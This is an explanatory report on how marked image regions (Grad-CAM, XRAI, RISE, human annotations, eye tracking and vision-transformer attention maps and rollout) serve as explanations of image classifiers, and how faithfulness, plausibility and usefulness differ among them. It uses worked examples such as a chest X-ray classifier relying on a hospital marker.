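# Attention-based and human-annotated regions as explanations of image models

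## What does it mean for a marked region to explain an image model's decision?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a number, called a class score, for each class it can recognise. A last step usually converts the scores to values between 0 and 1, which people read as probabilities, such as 0.92 for pneumonia and 0.03 for a hernia. The output includes no reasons for the scores. The network computes them from the pixels through millions of small calculations, and hardly any of these, on its own, corresponds to something a doctor or an engineer would call a reason for the decision.

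The most common way to explain an image model's decision is to mark part of the image. A heatmap laid over the image colours some areas red, and the viewer takes red to mean that those areas mattered to the decision. An outline or a box can also be used. A region of interest is any part of an image that a person or an algorithm has marked as important for a decision.

### Where the regions come from

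Marked regions can come from people, who draw around the important area, click on it, uncover it piece by piece in a blurred image, or look at the image while an eye tracker records their gaze. The result is a human importance map.

A marked region can also come from the attention weights of a transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token with information from the others, and an attention weight scales how much one token contributes to another. A heatmap of these weights is called an attention map, though it does not involve human attention.

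The remaining source is an attribution method, which scores areas of an image by their estimated effect on the model's output. A saliency map is any heatmap offered as an explanation of that output, whether it comes from attention weights or an attribution method. Three attribution methods recur in this research.

**Grad-CAM** is the best known. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of small grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. The method takes the score y of one chosen class and the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer. For every cell of every map it computes the gradient, meaning how much y would change if the value in that cell changed slightly. Averaging the gradients over a map gives that map a weight αₖ, and the heatmap is the weighted sum with its negative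 values set to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the older networks of the original paper, so the heatmap becomes a soft blob when stretched over the image. In networks that end in plain averaging followed by one linear layer, the map's cells add up to exactly the class score minus a constant, before negative values are removed. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) therefore describes such a map as a spatial rearrangement of the score, not an independent check on it.

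*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) produces regions with sharper edges. It first divides the image into overlapping segments, using six different settings so that no single segmentation decides the result. It then scores the pixels with integrated gradients, a technique that adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one. Pixels that match the baseline get a score of zero, so a black baseline alone would miss the black pixels of a beetle. XRAI therefore uses both a black and a white baseline. Starting from an empty mask, the algorithm repeatedly adds the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area, and it ranks the segments in the order they were added.

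**RISE** needs no access to the inside of the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover the image with thousands of random masks (4,000 for one network, 8,000 for another), run the model on each masked copy and average the masks, weighting each by the class score it produced. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) summarizes a pixel's value, leaving aside the masks' soft edges, as the model's mean prediction when that pixel stays visible. Running the model thousands of times is slow, and the maps can be noisy. But RISE does not depend on the model's architecture, so it is a useful control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it that way: if a method that reads gradients or activations cannot beat RISE, reading them brought no gain in faithfulness.

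All three methods are class-specific, meaning the map depends on the output it is supposed to explain. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" should differ.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

A region of interest can be good in at least three ways, and people who praise a heatmap often do not say which they mean.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the model's output depended on the marked region. Research on language models uses the term more broadly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The narrower sense suits images better because, as Müller (2024) notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a saliency map can show where the information came from but not what the model did with it. Nielsen, Ramachandran and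 colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, describe this narrower sense as how far the pixels that the map ranks as important really are important to the model.

Plausibility is the degree to which a marked region agrees with what people consider relevant. For example, a heatmap that highlights the dog is a plausible explanation of the label "dog". Asking people whether a heatmap looks right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. They also warn against judging faithfulness by reference answers that people supply, because these reflect what a model should do, while an explanation must also cover the model's mistakes. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, which may detect cows by the grass or cars by the road. A test that compares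 a classifier's heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the car will penalize the heatmap for correctly including the road.

Usefulness is the measured gain in a person's performance on a stated task when they are shown the explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measures this gain as a ratio. Participants study images together with the model's outputs, and one group also sees explanations. Both groups then predict the model's output on new images. The score is the accuracy of the group shown explanations divided by that of the other group, so 1 means no gain. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 when the task was to work out a classifier's bias towards snowy or grassy backgrounds, and 0.90 when it was to understand a strong classifier's errors. The definition includes the task because the same method can help with one task and not another.

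None of the three guarantees another. An explanation can be useful but completely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Müller, who reviewed 68 user studies, warns that a good score on automated tests of faithfulness or a close match with human-selected areas does not show that a saliency map will help.

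Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to measure. Nobody can directly observe a network's decision process in the terms an explanation uses, so researchers rely on substitutes such as deletion and insertion scores, which track the model's confidence as the top-ranked areas are removed or restored. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these substitutes rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary with the task and the model, and that validating them remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will misrepresent it somewhere. In an early test that supports this view, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of an image one at a time and compared the resulting changes in score with their heatmaps. The rank correlation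 for Grad-CAM was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement, which was still higher than for the older methods.

Researchers also do not yet use these terms consistently. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) treats eye-tracking data as ground truth and measures the "fidelity" of saliency maps to human gaze, which this report calls plausibility.

### An invented example: the hospital marker

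In an invented example, a classifier gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.92 for disease. A radiologist outlines a lesion in the lung. In the corner of the film is a small marker that only one hospital uses. An engineer greys out the lesion and runs the classifier again, and the score is 0.90. She then restores the lesion and greys out the marker, and the score drops to 0.31.

Hiding the lesion lowered the classifier's score by 0.02, and hiding the marker lowered it by 0.61. The radiologist's outline is plausible, since most colleagues would draw a similar one, but it is unfaithful as an explanation of this classifier's score. A heatmap concentrated on the marker would be faithful but implausible. The lesion alone was not enough to produce the original score, because the score fell to 0.31 when the marker was hidden and the lesion was still fully visible.

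The radiologist's outline may explain very well why the patient is ill. It fails only as an explanation of the first classifier. A second invented classifier, whose developers cropped the markers out of its training images, also returns 0.92 for the same film. Hiding the lesion lowers its output to 0.28, while hiding the marker lowers it only to 0.91, so the same outline is faithful to this classifier.

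Faithfulness is therefore a relation between a map and a model, and strictly also the image and output in question. Stefani and colleagues write a saliency map as S = Φ(f, x, c), where f is the model, x the image and c the class, and they write the human map simply as G. Because G does not depend on f, it stays the same when the model changes, and whether it matches what the model uses has to be tested for each model. A saliency map does depend on f, but it can still be unfaithful if the procedure Φ is a poor one.

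In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recorded where people looked as they searched street scenes for vehicles, then tested the gaze maps on object detectors, models that locate and label each object in an image. The gaze maps were generally more faithful to the detectors than gradient-based heatmaps were, even though they used no information from the detectors. Tuning heatmaps to resemble human gaze made them more plausible for both detectors and image classifiers, but it raised faithfulness only for detectors and lowered it for classifiers.

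The hospital marker has real counterparts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, found that a network could identify the source hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from one institution. Pneumonia was present in 1.2% of the films from that hospital and 34.2% of those from a second, so ranking the pooled films by hospital alone would have separated films with pneumonia from those without fairly well (an area under the curve of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance). DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran a test even closer to the invented one. Their saliency maps often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. When they swapped these markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative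 film, the predicted odds of disease shifted significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

Suspecting that a model uses a region does not show that it does, however. *DDxBasis* (2026) tested whether a small performance gap arose because a chest X-ray classifier was exploiting the black corners that appear on rotated films. Filling in the corners reduced them from 4.6% to 0.2% of the film, but the gap barely changed (0.046 before, 0.051 after), so the classifier was not using them.

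A plausible map can also mislead by making a wrong answer seem credible. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest in three test sets from the United States and Vietnam. For their convolutional network, the typical concentration was about one and a half times that of an evenly spread map, and it was much the same for correct and mistaken findings. Concentration helped tell the two apart only on the Vietnamese films, where the model's own confidence did so better. The researchers suggest that maps for mistaken findings also concentrate on the chest because a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies there too.

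### When human and model regions disagree

Many studies lay a human importance map beside a saliency map and compute the overlap, which tends to be low or middling. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, list three things that such a mismatch could mean:

- The model uses unsuitable areas of the image.
- The saliency map misreports which areas the model used.
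- People are mistaken about which areas matter most.

The first classifier in the invented example illustrates unsuitable areas, because its score depends on the marker, where the heatmap lies, while the radiologist's outline lies on the lesion. The second classifier would illustrate a misreporting map if a poor attribution method wrongly put its heatmap on the marker too. In both cases, the heatmap's overlap with the outline is zero. Overlap is calculated from the heatmap and the outline alone, not from the model's behaviour, so no refinement of the overlap measure could distinguish the two cases.

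People can misjudge which parts of a scene matter most for recognising it. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and others in which participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by this importance, putting the main object first and neglecting its surroundings. A new group then saw the segments one by one, and needed fewer to name the scene when a model had ranked them than when people had. Müller and colleagues are cautious about this result, because a ranking task may not capture what people use when they simply look at a scene.

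Telling these readings apart requires an intervention, such as hiding the area the heatmap marks. If the model's score barely changes, the heatmap is probably wrong about what the model used. If the score drops sharply, the heatmap is right about the model, but it is still unclear whether the model or people used the better evidence. Müller and colleagues addressed that question by showing people and a network only the marked segments and checking whether each could still classify the image. Human and network performance largely agreed on segments from attribution methods. Grad-CAM's segments worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but badly for objects, while XRAI's showed the opposite pattern. Human and network performance diverged on segments made by people.

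Testing a medical classifier at a new hospital can reveal shortcuts, because markers from the old hospital should no longer predict disease there. DeGrave and colleagues found this test insufficient. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets, so a classifier that relied on either could still score well at the new hospital.

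## How do people mark the regions that matter, and do the methods agree?

A human importance map depends on the image and on the tools and instructions that researchers give the people who make it. The same person might outline a whole lighthouse when drawing with a mouse, look only at its lantern when their eyes are tracked, and uncover some of the coastline when asked to sharpen parts of a blurred picture. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies that compared human maps with saliency maps. They found that annotation protocols varied widely and that no study had tested how the choice of protocol affects the comparison.

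### Boxes, outlines and rankings

Bounding boxes and segmentation masks are the easiest human marks to obtain, because many image datasets already include them for training object detectors. A box includes some background at its corners, while a mask follows the object's edge. Both show where an object is, but not which part of it people need to recognise it, or whether the surroundings help.

Annotators who draw a polygon or a lasso choose the area themselves. An outline marks each part of the image as either important or not, so degrees of importance appear only when researchers add up the outlines of several people. Müller and colleagues say that people may outline the object that defines the category when they relied on its surroundings, or may mark far more than they needed, such as all the sand in a desert. Drawing is deliberate, but people may not be aware of what they used to recognise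 a scene.

In the experiment by Zhang and others, people ranked ready-made segments. This gives a graded map from each person, but it encourages people to put the main object first. In another study, people could select only areas inside the object's segmentation mask, so they could not mark any context.

Expert outlines are useful where ordinary annotators would not know what to mark. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) needed regions that distinguish very similar birds, such as the Bohemian waxwing and the cedar waxwing. Their dataset already had labels for body parts and attributes, such as beak shape, but these could not separate such close species. The researchers took two to four distinguishing features per species from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online identification guide and masked each visible one by hand in 300 photographs, 60 for each of five species.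 The masks omit any cue that the guide does not list, and a network may use such a cue to tell the birds apart.

### Uncovering a blurred image

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected maps of the regions people used in a task where a person or a model answers a question about a picture. Crowdworkers saw a question and a blurred photograph, and rubbed the mouse over the parts they wanted to sharpen. Repeated rubbing made an area sharper, so even one person's map ranges from faint where they searched to strong where they found what they needed.

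The researchers compared three versions of the task by asking a second group of people to answer the questions from the partly sharpened images.

| What the annotators saw | Second group's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred image, question and correct answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, question, correct answer and sharp original | 71.2% |

People scored 80.0% on the original photographs. Annotators who did not know the answer often stopped too early. Asked how many players there were, someone might uncover two, answer "two" and never find the third. Annotators who also saw the sharp original did worst, perhaps because they had to imagine what a person without it would need.

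Das and colleagues chose the middle version and collected maps for almost 60,000 pairs of questions and images. Annotators, who knew the answer, had to uncover as little of the image as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. The maps therefore show what annotators thought another person would need to see, which may differ from what anyone would use to find the answer.

Deblurring can also include irrelevant areas, because annotators may have to uncover a place before they can tell that it does not matter. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) lists this as a source of noise. But crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly, which gives them a reason to uncover little.

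If the second group can answer from a partly sharpened image, the sharpened region is sufficient, but it may not be necessary. For a question about which animal is in the picture, the area around the cat is sufficient, and so is any larger area that contains the cat. Das and colleagues consider the problem of finding the smallest sufficient region ill-posed at the level of pixels, because people could probably still answer with random pixels blacked out.

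Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues (2017), in *BubbleView*, had people click on a blurred image instead of rubbing it, with each click revealing a small circle at full sharpness. People clicked about a third as often as their eyes would have settled on a new spot, so a click is a more deliberate choice than a glance.

Kim and colleagues tested whether clicks could stand in for eye tracking by measuring how well click maps predicted where laboratory viewers had looked. They divided this score by a benchmark, which was how well the viewers' gazes predicted one another. Ten people's clicks reached about 90% of the benchmark for charts that people had to describe. Twelve people's clicks reached 78% for photographs of everyday scenes, which people explored without a task.

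The researchers estimated that the figure for photographs would rise only to 82% with unlimited participants. The remaining gap must come from a systematic difference between clicking and looking. Part of this difference is centre bias, people's tendency to look near the middle of a picture whatever it contains, which the click maps did not show.

The blur also affects the map. On posters and advertisements, Kim and colleagues saw that people might not click an element because it had blended into the background, or because they could still recognise it without clicking. They also compared the clicks on these designs with areas that other people had marked as important. The two methods ranked the parts of a design similarly but not identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.60.

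Recording continuous mouse movements instead of clicks captures the path between interesting places as well as the places themselves. SALICON, which records mouse movements, needed more than 30 participants to match eye-tracking data as well as the click-based BubbleView did with 12.

### Random bubbles and correct outlines

In the Bubbles method, which the psychologists Gosselin and Schyns introduced in 2001, a computer chooses what to reveal instead of letting people choose. It covers the image except for a few randomly placed holes, and people try to recognise what is in it. After thousands of trials, researchers treat the areas that were visible when people answered correctly as the important ones.

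*MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) compared Bubbles with object outlines on 40 photographs. Participants saw each picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it contained. For the object-only condition, the researchers traced every object by hand and greyed out everything else. For Bubbles, they made 50 masked versions of each photograph, each with 20 soft-edged holes, and collected about 36,000 responses. They weighted the masks by people's accuracy, combined them into one map per photograph, and tested new images that showed only the top-ranked areas.

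Muzellec and colleagues measured both accuracy and what they call consistency, the correlation across photographs between people's accuracy on the masked version and on the original. Consistency is high when the photographs people find hard in full are also hard for them when masked.

With object-only images, people recognised objects from their outline and contents alone with an accuracy of 0.93. Consistency was only 0.38, because their successes and mistakes followed a different pattern from those on the full photographs. At one of the visibility levels tested, the Bubbles images gave lower accuracy (0.83) but higher consistency (0.56).

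For example, suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a brown sofa, and people often miss the dog at a glance. The dog is easy to see once it is cut out and placed on plain grey. The outline is correct, but the cut-out has removed the background that made the dog hard to recognise. Cutting a distant bird out of a photograph also removes the sky, which may have helped people recognise the bird. An outline also gives a dog's tail the same importance as its face, even if people recognise the dog by its face.

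The size of the gap in consistency is less certain than its direction. The object-only and Bubbles images showed different amounts of the picture, and accuracy as high as 0.93 leaves little variation between photographs to correlate. The Bubbles maps also had an advantage because the researchers built them from people's responses to the same 40 photographs.

Bubbles can miss features that matter only in combination, because its small random holes tend to show features in isolation. It also assumes that people rely on the same features every time they see an image.

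To avoid running so many trials, Muzellec and colleagues propose using a network to find the important areas. They chose the network whose accuracy on individual images best matched people's, computed a saliency map from its gradients and kept only the top-ranked pixels. People recognised the objects with an accuracy of 0.84 when only 5% of the pixels were visible. Consistency was somewhat higher than with Bubbles, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

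These masks may be an easy way to form hypotheses about human vision. They could not replace a human importance map in a test of the network that produced them, because the comparison would be circular.

### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records where people's eyes pause during a task, so people do not have to know or report which regions they used. For this reason, many researchers treat gaze as the best available standard.

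Gaze maps still omit things that matter. People see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their vision, but they can grasp what kind of scene they are looking at without moving their eyes. Gaze maps don't record what people pick up from the rest of the picture in that first moment.

Gaze maps also include places that did not matter. Faces attract the eye even when they have nothing to do with the task, and centre bias adds gaze pauses near the middle of the image. When people search for something, they look where it is likely to be, so the map includes likely places where it turned out not to be.

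Yang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *HSI* that gaze is more objective than manual labels, which depend on what annotators believe is important. They built the Human Saliency Benchmark, a set of gaze maps for judging attribution methods, and first tested whether the task affects where people look. Twenty people looked freely at 160 pictures, then in a second session saw the same pictures with a category label and typed an explanation of why the label fitted. Their gaze was more concentrated on a few key features when they were explaining. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so familiarity with the pictures may have contributed to the difference.

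The full benchmark study had 62 participants, all of whom typed explanations. An algorithm sorted them into 47 "explorative" viewers, who spread their gaze over many features, and 15 "focused" viewers. Two data scientists rated the explanations, and people with a more explorative gaze tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.48, after adjusting for proficiency in English). Yang and colleagues therefore kept only the explorative group's gaze for the benchmark.

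That choice weakens the claim to objectivity. The eye tracker's measurements may be objective, but whose gaze was kept depended on two people's opinions of what a good explanation is. Someone writing an explanation may also look around for details to mention after recognising the object.

### Speed, coverage and agreement

*Grid Labeling* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four annotation tools on 18 charts rather than photographs. Each participant used one tool to mark the areas needed to answer questions about the charts. The first tool was BubbleView. With the second, ImportAnnots, people painted over important areas using the mouse. With the other two, people clicked on blocks of the chart. One used an 8 by 8 grid, and the other, the adaptive grid, fitted the blocks to the chart's text and graphics.

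No tool was best at everything:

- **Speed:** BubbleView took the least time per chart.
- **Clicks:** ImportAnnots needed the fewest, because one stroke of the mouse can cover a large area.
- **Coverage:** Both grids let people mark more area for the same distance of mouse travel.
- **Agreement:** The adaptive grid needed the fewest participants to produce a map at least 90% similar to the one from the whole group, on four of five similarity measures.

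Chang and colleagues gave the groups different instructions as well as different tools. They asked the BubbleView group only to answer the questions, and asked the others to mark what was important for answering them, so BubbleView may have been faster partly because its task was easier. The grids' high agreement is also hard to interpret, because two people who click anywhere within the same block produce identical marks, even if they had different details in mind. Agreement shows that a tool gives repeatable maps, but a coarse tool can do this even when its maps are inaccurate.

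Chang and colleagues also showed that the regions people mark depend heavily on the question they are asked. When people marked whatever they found important in a bar chart, their marks spread across the chart, with somewhat more at the top and on the title. When they were asked about the minimum value, their marks clustered around the smallest bar.

### Three protocols on the same photographs

Müller and colleagues had the same people mark the same photographs in three ways, and compared each result with a network's saliency map. They chose 60 images from Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. Twenty showed objects (lighthouses or windmills), 20 showed indoor scenes (offices or dining rooms) and 20 showed landscapes (deserts or wheat fields). Of the 28 participants, 25 had usable eye-tracking data.

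In every round, participants pressed a key to say which of the six categories they saw. The rounds differed in what else they had to do:

- **Spontaneous gaze:** They only classified the image while the tracker recorded their eyes.
- **Gaze-pointing:** They deliberately looked at the areas most relevant to their decision.
- **Drawing:** After classifying the image, they drew a polygon around the relevant area with the mouse.

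Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so that the later instructions could not influence spontaneous gaze. People had therefore already seen each image twice before the drawing round.

The network was a ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network that the researchers had trained on Places365. They computed its Grad-CAM map for the correct category, even when the network predicted another. They added up the 25 people's data for each protocol, weighting each pause of the eyes by its length and ignoring pauses shorter than 180 milliseconds. They then kept only the top-ranked 5% of the image area in every map, human or Grad-CAM.

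To compare two of these regions, Müller and colleagues used the Dice score, a common localisation score:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the sizes of the two regions, and |A ∩ B| is the size of their overlap. The score is 0 when the regions do not overlap and 1 when they are identical. For example, if the human region and the Grad-CAM region each cover 5% of a 400-cell grid, each has 20 cells. If they share 8 cells, the score is 2 × 8 / (20 + 20) = 0.40. When the regions are the same size, the score is the fraction of each region that the other covers. Two regions of this size placed at random would score about 0.05 on average.

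The average scores were as follows:

| Regions compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze and Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gaze-pointing and Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing and Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Spontaneous gaze and gaze-pointing | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Spontaneous gaze and drawing | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gaze-pointing and drawing | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

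For objects, drawings overlapped with Grad-CAM clearly more than either kind of gaze did. In one image, for example, people drew around a lighthouse but also looked at nearby boats. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze overlapped least with Grad-CAM. For landscapes, the differences between protocols were not statistically significant, and the score for drawings was close to what random placement would give.

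With the same network and attribution method, a study that used only drawings of lighthouses and windmills would have found fairly good agreement between people and the network, while one that used only drawings of deserts and wheat fields would have found almost none.

The human maps also differed from one another, as the lower half of the table shows. On landscapes, the areas people drew overlapped by only 0.17 with the areas they had spontaneously looked at. The two kinds of gaze were much more alike. Müller and colleagues suggest that people who are classifying an image already look at the areas they would deliberately point out. Yang and colleagues found that instructions had a larger effect, but they compared explaining with free viewing, in which people don't have to choose a category.

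The results also depended on the similarity measure. When Müller and colleagues correlated the complete maps, before reducing them to the most heavily marked 5%, drawings correlated with Grad-CAM at 0.55 for objects, 0.52 for indoor scenes and 0.55 for landscapes, while both kinds of gaze correlated with it at between 0.24 and 0.33. On landscapes, drawings therefore matched Grad-CAM better than gaze did across the whole image, even though their most heavily marked areas barely overlapped with Grad-CAM's. The researchers consider both measures valid, since one compares where marking is heaviest and the other compares how it is spread over the whole image.

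A closer match with Grad-CAM does not make drawing the better protocol. Choosing the protocol that makes people and networks look most similar would be circular if the aim is to find out whether they use similar areas. In a later study of image segments, Müller and colleagues ran an independent check by testing whether the marked areas were enough for people and a network to recognize the image. They recommend drawing when the relevant area is obvious, as with a lighthouse, and eye tracking when it is a matter of preference.

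The experiment covered one network, one attribution method and six categories that were mostly easy to tell apart. People can rule out a desert as soon as they glimpse a person at a desk, so they may have looked less carefully than they would with harder choices. All the scores measure plausibility, because the researchers did not hide any part of an image to see whether the network's output changed.

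### Disagreement between annotators

People who follow the same protocol also disagree. Das and colleagues collected three deblurring maps for each question in a test set, and the average rank correlation between different people's maps was 0.623. The benchmark for a model's map should therefore be about 0.62 rather than 1, since a map with that score matches people as well as they match one another.

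Some of that agreement has little to do with the question. Das and colleagues tested a program that predicts where people look when they view a picture without a task. Although it had no access to the question, its maps correlated with the human maps at 0.497, compared with 0.264 for the best question-answering model. Both the program's maps and the human maps tended to highlight the centre of the picture, possibly because the question writers had asked about whatever was there. When the researchers removed every human map that correlated positively with a central blob, the program's correlation fell to −0.063 and the model's to 0.114.

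Most studies average or add up individual maps before comparing them with a model. With gaze, this is practical because one person may pause only once or twice on an image, which is too little for a map. But the combined map can hide that people followed different strategies. For the office images in Müller and colleagues' experiment, some participants outlined a single object such as the computer screen, some outlined the desk area and some outlined almost the entire room. If the screen stands on the desk, all three outlines contain it, so it gets the highest total, even though many participants thought that more than the screen was relevant.

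In the desert images, some participants outlined most of the sand and others only a small patch of it. Suppose 12 people outline all the sand and 13 each outline a small patch somewhere in it. Every point in the sand is then inside at least 12 outlines, and the totals are highest where a few of the small patches happen to overlap. Another 25 people would probably produce a different top 5%, which may partly explain why drawings of landscapes overlapped so little with Grad-CAM.

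Across all 25 participants, the drawings covered 14.3% of the average object image, 73.7% of the average indoor scene and 60.5% of the average landscape. Spontaneous gaze covered 11.0%, 18.5% and 22.6%, respectively. These areas include everything that at least one person marked or looked at, so they reflect differences between people as well as the size of each person's region. Cutting every map to 5% makes the overlap scores easier to compare but removes this information. If a study reports only the overlap with the combined map, readers cannot tell whether a low score arose because the model differs from people or because people differ from one another.

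## How are attention weights turned into a region?

An attention map needs no annotators because all its numbers come from running the model once. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the base vision transformer computes about 5.6 million attention weights, far too many to look at, while the map that people see has 196 cells. Researchers have devised several ways to reduce these weights to a map, and these methods can mark different regions for the same image and model.

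### Inside a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a text transformer to images by treating image patches like words. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 image gives a 14 by 14 grid. The network multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a token, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base version, and adds a learned list that encodes the patch's position. It also places a classification token, which does not correspond to any part of the image, before the patch tokens. The network computes the class scores from this token alone, so a patch can affect the scores only through the classification token.

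The base version has 12 layers. In each layer, the network computes three shorter lists from every token: a query, a key and a value. Token i's query and token j's key determine how much i takes from j, and j's value is what i takes. If queries and keys have d numbers each, the attention weight is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results. The exponentials in the softmax make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes each token's weights add up to 1. For all tokens at once, the formula is A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d). Row i of A holds token i's weights on all tokens, including itself. The result for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ.

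Each layer makes this calculation in parallel in several attention heads (12 in the base version), each with its own learned queries, keys and values. The layer joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token's existing list. This addition, called a residual connection, lets the layer retain the token's earlier information. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, with its own residual connection.

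How much a token contributes to an attention head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight, so a token whose value vector is close to zero contributes little even at a weight of 0.9. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention weights, since this ignores the values and all the other layers of the network.

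### Last-layer attention

The simplest attention map uses only the last layer, whose output for the classification token leads directly to the class scores. It takes four steps:

1. Take the classification token's row from each head's attention matrix.
2. Average these rows over the heads.
3. Drop the classification token's weight on itself, which leaves one number per patch.
4. Arrange the numbers in the patch grid and enlarge it to the size of the image.

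Some researchers display attention heads separately instead of averaging them. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, did this for the last layer of a network trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, and found that the maps followed object boundaries. DINO's training involves no classes, so these maps do not explain a class score. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) also states that DINO's last-layer maps often highlight the main objects, but it calls the classification token noisy and looks for alternatives.

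Some vision transformers have no classification token, so their attention matrices have no classification row to turn into a region. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens instead worked about as well, once they had adjusted the learning rate.

Last-layer attention weights also don't account for the mixing between patches in earlier layers. Each patch's token has been mixed with the others eleven times before it enters the twelfth layer, so it no longer describes only that patch.

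### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original input. They simplify a layer to its attention and its residual connection. If V holds the tokens and A the attention weights averaged over heads, the layer turns V into V + AV, or (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of A + I adds up to 2, so they halve it:

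Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

They then multiply the matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The map is the classification token's row of this product, without its first entry. Some versions, such as the one in *GMAR* (2025), multiply A + I without halving it. This makes every patch's score 2ᴸ times as large, so the scores' relative sizes don't change.

As an invented example, take a network with two layers, a classification token and two patches. In layer 1, the attention rows are:

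| Token | Weight on classification token | Weight on patch 1 | Weight on patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Patch 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In layer 2, the classification token's row is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Last-layer attention therefore favours patch 1 by 7 to 1.

For rollout, halving the layer 1 weights and adding half the identity matrix gives rows of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0.05, 0.95). The classification token's row in layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). Information from each patch can reach the final classification token through any of the three tokens that layer 1 produces:

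| Token after layer 1 | Share taken in layer 2 | Contribution from patch 1 | Contribution from patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Patch 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 | 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 |
| Patch 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| **Total** | | **0.3325** | **0.3075** |

The two patches now score almost the same. Patch 1's token gets most of the attention in layer 2, but in this calculation 40% of the information in that token already comes from patch 2. The classification token also received equal amounts of information from both patches in layer 1, and last-layer attention leaves out that earlier step.

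The result depends heavily on the assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute half each. Without the identity matrix, patch 2 would score higher, by 0.73 to 0.23. Raising attention's share from 50% to about 55% is enough to put patch 2 ahead. In a real network, the balance depends on how large the numbers are in the lists that the layer adds together, which rollout does not measure. Rollout also leaves out the values and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the tokens change.

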